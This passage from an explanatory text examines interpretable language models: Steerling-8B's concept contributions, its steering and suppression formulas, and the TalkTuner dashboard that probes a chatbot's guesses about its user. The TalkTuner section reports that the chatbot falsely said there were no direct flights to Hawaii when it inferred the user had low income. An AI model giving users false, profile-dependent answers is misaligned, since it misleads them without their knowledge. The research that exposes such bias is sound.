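|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord legal relations (known) | 0.8 | 3.0 | +2.4 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Telephone conversations (known) | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
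| A discovered concept | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Residual | – | – | +0.3 | – | +0.7 |
| Total | | | 3.0 | | 2.0 |

"Deposit" leads by one point, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. If the software deletes only the landlord concept's contributions, the scores become 0.6 and 1.6, and the probability of "deposit" falls to 27 percent.

The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts for each token. A 200-token reply could still involve 32,000 contributions, far more than people in the earlier tests of mental models could follow. Guide Labs therefore adds up each concept's contributions over a passage and shows only the largest. In one example from the technical report, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The top five concepts for part of the reply include "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets"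 (0.011) and "Second-Person Address" (0.0064). The first two roughly describe the passage's topic, which the user could learn by reading it, and none of the three is a reason to believe the advice.

The discovered concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one, get their names afterwards from the tokens whose scores they raise most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists concepts for British spelling, for typing errors and for "you" in six languages. These names are post-hoc explanations of numbers in the model, although the model does use the numbers in its calculation. On the company's measure of coherence, most known concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45 and most discovered ones around 0.20 to 0.30.

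The link to training data is weaker still. According to the technical report, the software retrieves passages similar to the output, and the report does not claim that they influenced it. The release post, however, describes the link as showing which training data drove the output.

### Adding and removing a concept

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the software scales the concept's list of numbers to length 1, which gives a direction e, and adds γe to the network's internal numbers at every blank. It does this from a chosen layer onwards. Some concepts affect scores more strongly than others, so the software sets the strength separately for each:

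γ = τ / (the largest value of e · W_y over all tokens)

If adding e once raises the most affected token by 0.5, and the target τ is 4, then γ is 8.

Suppression uses a negative γ and also lowers the scores directly. Simply subtracting a concept causes trouble, because tokens that the concept had pushed down now rise. When the team subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The software therefore lowers only the tokens that the concept favours:

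new score(y) = score(y) − s × max(0, e · W_y)

where s sets how strongly to suppress it.

Prompting a model to write about landlords is easier than steering it, but Nguyen (2026) argues in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that hostile users can override a system's written instructions, and that prompting doesn't reveal what inside the model produced the result. Nguyen tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and used Mistral to score how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it was written. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with prompting.

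The technical report does compare them, on 72 concepts. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

| Version of the model | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | None | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training | Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
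| After further training | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept but worse text, and prompting had the best combined score. The gap is smaller in the last row, though further training may have improved prompting too. Mistral also wrote the tags and named the concepts, so it is not an independent judge of whether a text expresses them.

In the version after main training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team injected them. Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of injected concepts in the model's training. It then trained the model to respond to them by rewarding it for activating the injected concept and for favouring words typical of that concept. The need for this extra training suggests that steering is not a direct consequence of the linear design, contrary to Nguyen's description. An injected concept has to pass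 through later, nonlinear layers before it reaches the part of the model that users can read.

These tests measured the effect of adding a concept. Suppressing one is probably harder to guarantee, because a model with "tenant-landlord legal relations" suppressed may still write about the same subject using concepts for contracts or housing.

### What the concepts cost in performance

The benchmark results are also the company's own. Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, ahead of LLaMA 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but behind LLaMA 3 8B (60.0), Gemma 1 7B (60.4), LLaDA 8B (61.8) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3). Guide Labs stresses that each of these models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training. The other models' scores come from their developers, who may have run the tests differently. Those models are also small, and most are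 from 2023 and 2024, so performing similarly is a modest standard for 2026.

Training the same network with and without concepts is a better test of how much they reduce performance. Guide Labs did this with smaller models and concludes that concepts cause a small loss that does not grow with scale. However, the concept module made up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4 percent in Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs acknowledges in its technical report that this distorts the trend.

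### What the exact sum establishes

Penalizing a model for concept values that don't match the labels teaches it to produce the right values, but doesn't force it to use them when choosing words. The model could choose its words through computations that nobody can interpret and produce plausible concept values alongside. The displayed concepts would still look convincing because they fit the text, even if they had no effect on it.

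The exact sum answers part of this, because each contribution is a term in the score itself, whereas LIME estimates contributions with a second model. If the software deletes the landlord concept and holds everything else fixed, the score of "deposit" falls by exactly 2.4. A known concept with a large contribution therefore affects the score at the last step.

Guide Labs defines the residual as h minus the two concept parts, so the three would add up to exactly h even if the concept values were random numbers. In normal use, the last step therefore receives the same h that it would have received without any concepts. Steerling is also not strictly a concept bottleneck model, since the residual lets information past the concepts.

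What matters is how much of the prediction the residual carries. Guide Labs randomly switches off part of it during training, which pushes the network to rely on the concepts. It then measures

concept share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's total contribution to a token's score. The average share in the finished model is 87.6 percent. In the landlord example, the known concepts contribute 2.3 to "deposit", the discovered one 0.4 and the residual 0.3, a share of 90 percent. If the known concepts had contributed 0.4 and the discovered one 2.3, the share would be the same, although most of the prediction would then depend on a concept that nobody had defined in advance. The headline figure can't distinguish these cases.

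Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the sum, because it shows the concepts can support many predictions without the residual. The residual still seems useful during training. Small test models trained without one scored about 31 percent on a sentence-completion test, compared with 36 percent for those trained with one.

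None of this shows that the names are right. A value can affect the output and still carry more information than its name describes, which is the same leakage that can mislead a doctor who corrects an x-ray concept. The technical report gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender, so its name would be incomplete even though its contribution would be correct.

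Guide Labs tries to limit leakage by sometimes feeding the true labels, instead of the model's own values, into the last step during training. This appears to help. When Mistral rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens it favours, small models that kept receiving true labels half the time scored about 3.7 out of 5, while those that soon had to rely entirely on their own values scored about 2.6. Steerling-8B scored 3.77, which suggests that most names are roughly right, though many may not be. A second penalty discourages overlap between known and discovered concepts, but it detects only linear relationships. The two sets can therefore pass this kind of check and still share information, as the curves of a GAM can.

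The company reports an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts, but as with image concepts, precision can still be low. If 10 of 10,000 passages are about landlords, a detector with that AUC could find 9 of them while wrongly flagging 999 others. With a stricter threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the landlord passages.

The sum also starts at h, so it doesn't explain the 32 layers before it. If a user's dialect had led the network to activate a concept such as "low-income housing", the display would show how that concept affected the reply, but not that the dialect had triggered it. Guide Labs has a separate method for estimating which words in the prompt influenced the output, which might give the user a clue.

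Researchers could test the names more directly by having people mark the concepts in new passages, then replacing the model's concept values with these true values while keeping the residual fixed. The leakage tests on images used the same kind of replacement.

### Other ways to build concepts into text models

The technical report reviews several designs that academic groups had already tried. Ismail and others (2024) extended concept bottleneck models so that they could generate new content. They added an unlabelled part to hold whatever the named concepts missed, and Steerling has the same division. Sun and others (2025) used ChatGPT to define concepts for three text datasets, with categories such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. Guide Labs correctly considers such lists too narrow for a general language model, but a list made for one task can be short enough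 for a user to check, unlike a list of 33,732 concepts. Participants in the email trial, for example, could check all six concepts.

Luo and others (2024) used 40,000 common words as concepts to steer an existing model. That list is longer than Steerling's, but single words can't represent ideas that take several sentences to express. The Backpack models of Hewitt and others (2023) give every token a set of "sense vectors" instead of using named concepts. Because there are no labels to match, these models can't learn to match them only superficially, but someone has to work out what each sense means.

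### A dashboard for an ordinary chatbot

A developer can also look for concepts in a language model that wasn't designed to have them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot. Their system, TalkTuner, estimates the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chatbot's internal numbers. A panel beside the conversation shows these estimates as percentages and updates them as the user types. The user can also set a value, such as 100 percent for "male", and have the chatbot answer again.

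The estimates come from probes, each of which computes a weighted sum of 5,120 of the chatbot's internal numbers and converts it to a probability the same way a GAM converts its total. The researchers trained the probes on 13,900 conversations that language models had written while playing different kinds of users. They change the chatbot's behaviour by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the internal numbers in ten of the chatbot's layers.

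They trained one set of probes to read the attributes and another to control them. They tested control with 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and GPT-4 judged whether the altered answers matched the intended kind of user.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute identified, reading probes | 98 percent | 94 percent | 96 percent | 97 percent |
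| Attribute identified, control probes | 96 percent | 91 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| Answers changed as intended, reading probes | 90 percent | 80 percent | 87 percent | 93 percent |
| Answers changed as intended, control probes | 100 percent | 93 percent | 100 percent | 97 percent |

The probes that were best at identifying an attribute were not the best at changing the answers, so the percentage on the panel and the control beside it rely on different calculations. If a user sets the control to "male" and the answer changes, this shows that the control works, but not that the displayed estimate shaped the first answer. The accuracy figures also come from conversations generated by a language model, and real users, such as older adults, may not write the way the model portrays them.

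The controls can still expose behaviour that users would want to know about. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

Chen and colleagues then had 19 people use the system. The participants appreciated seeing the chatbot's estimates, which helped them notice biased answers, and they felt more in control. Sixteen of the 19 were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and all had used chatbots before. People with that background may be more willing than most to question the percentages they see. Users can also feel in control without getting better answers, or feel that they understand a model when they don't.

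The 19 people who tried TalkTuner saw a working display while they talked to a chatbot. In the Guide Labs work, people rated tags and concept names, while a language model judged the steering. The company's online game, in which players match concepts to words, is a demonstration rather than an experiment.

A further experiment on the Hawaii question could compare people who have the dashboard, people who can only add a sentence to the prompt, such as "don't assume anything about my income", and people who have the plain chatbot. Researchers could count how many in each group found out that there were direct flights.
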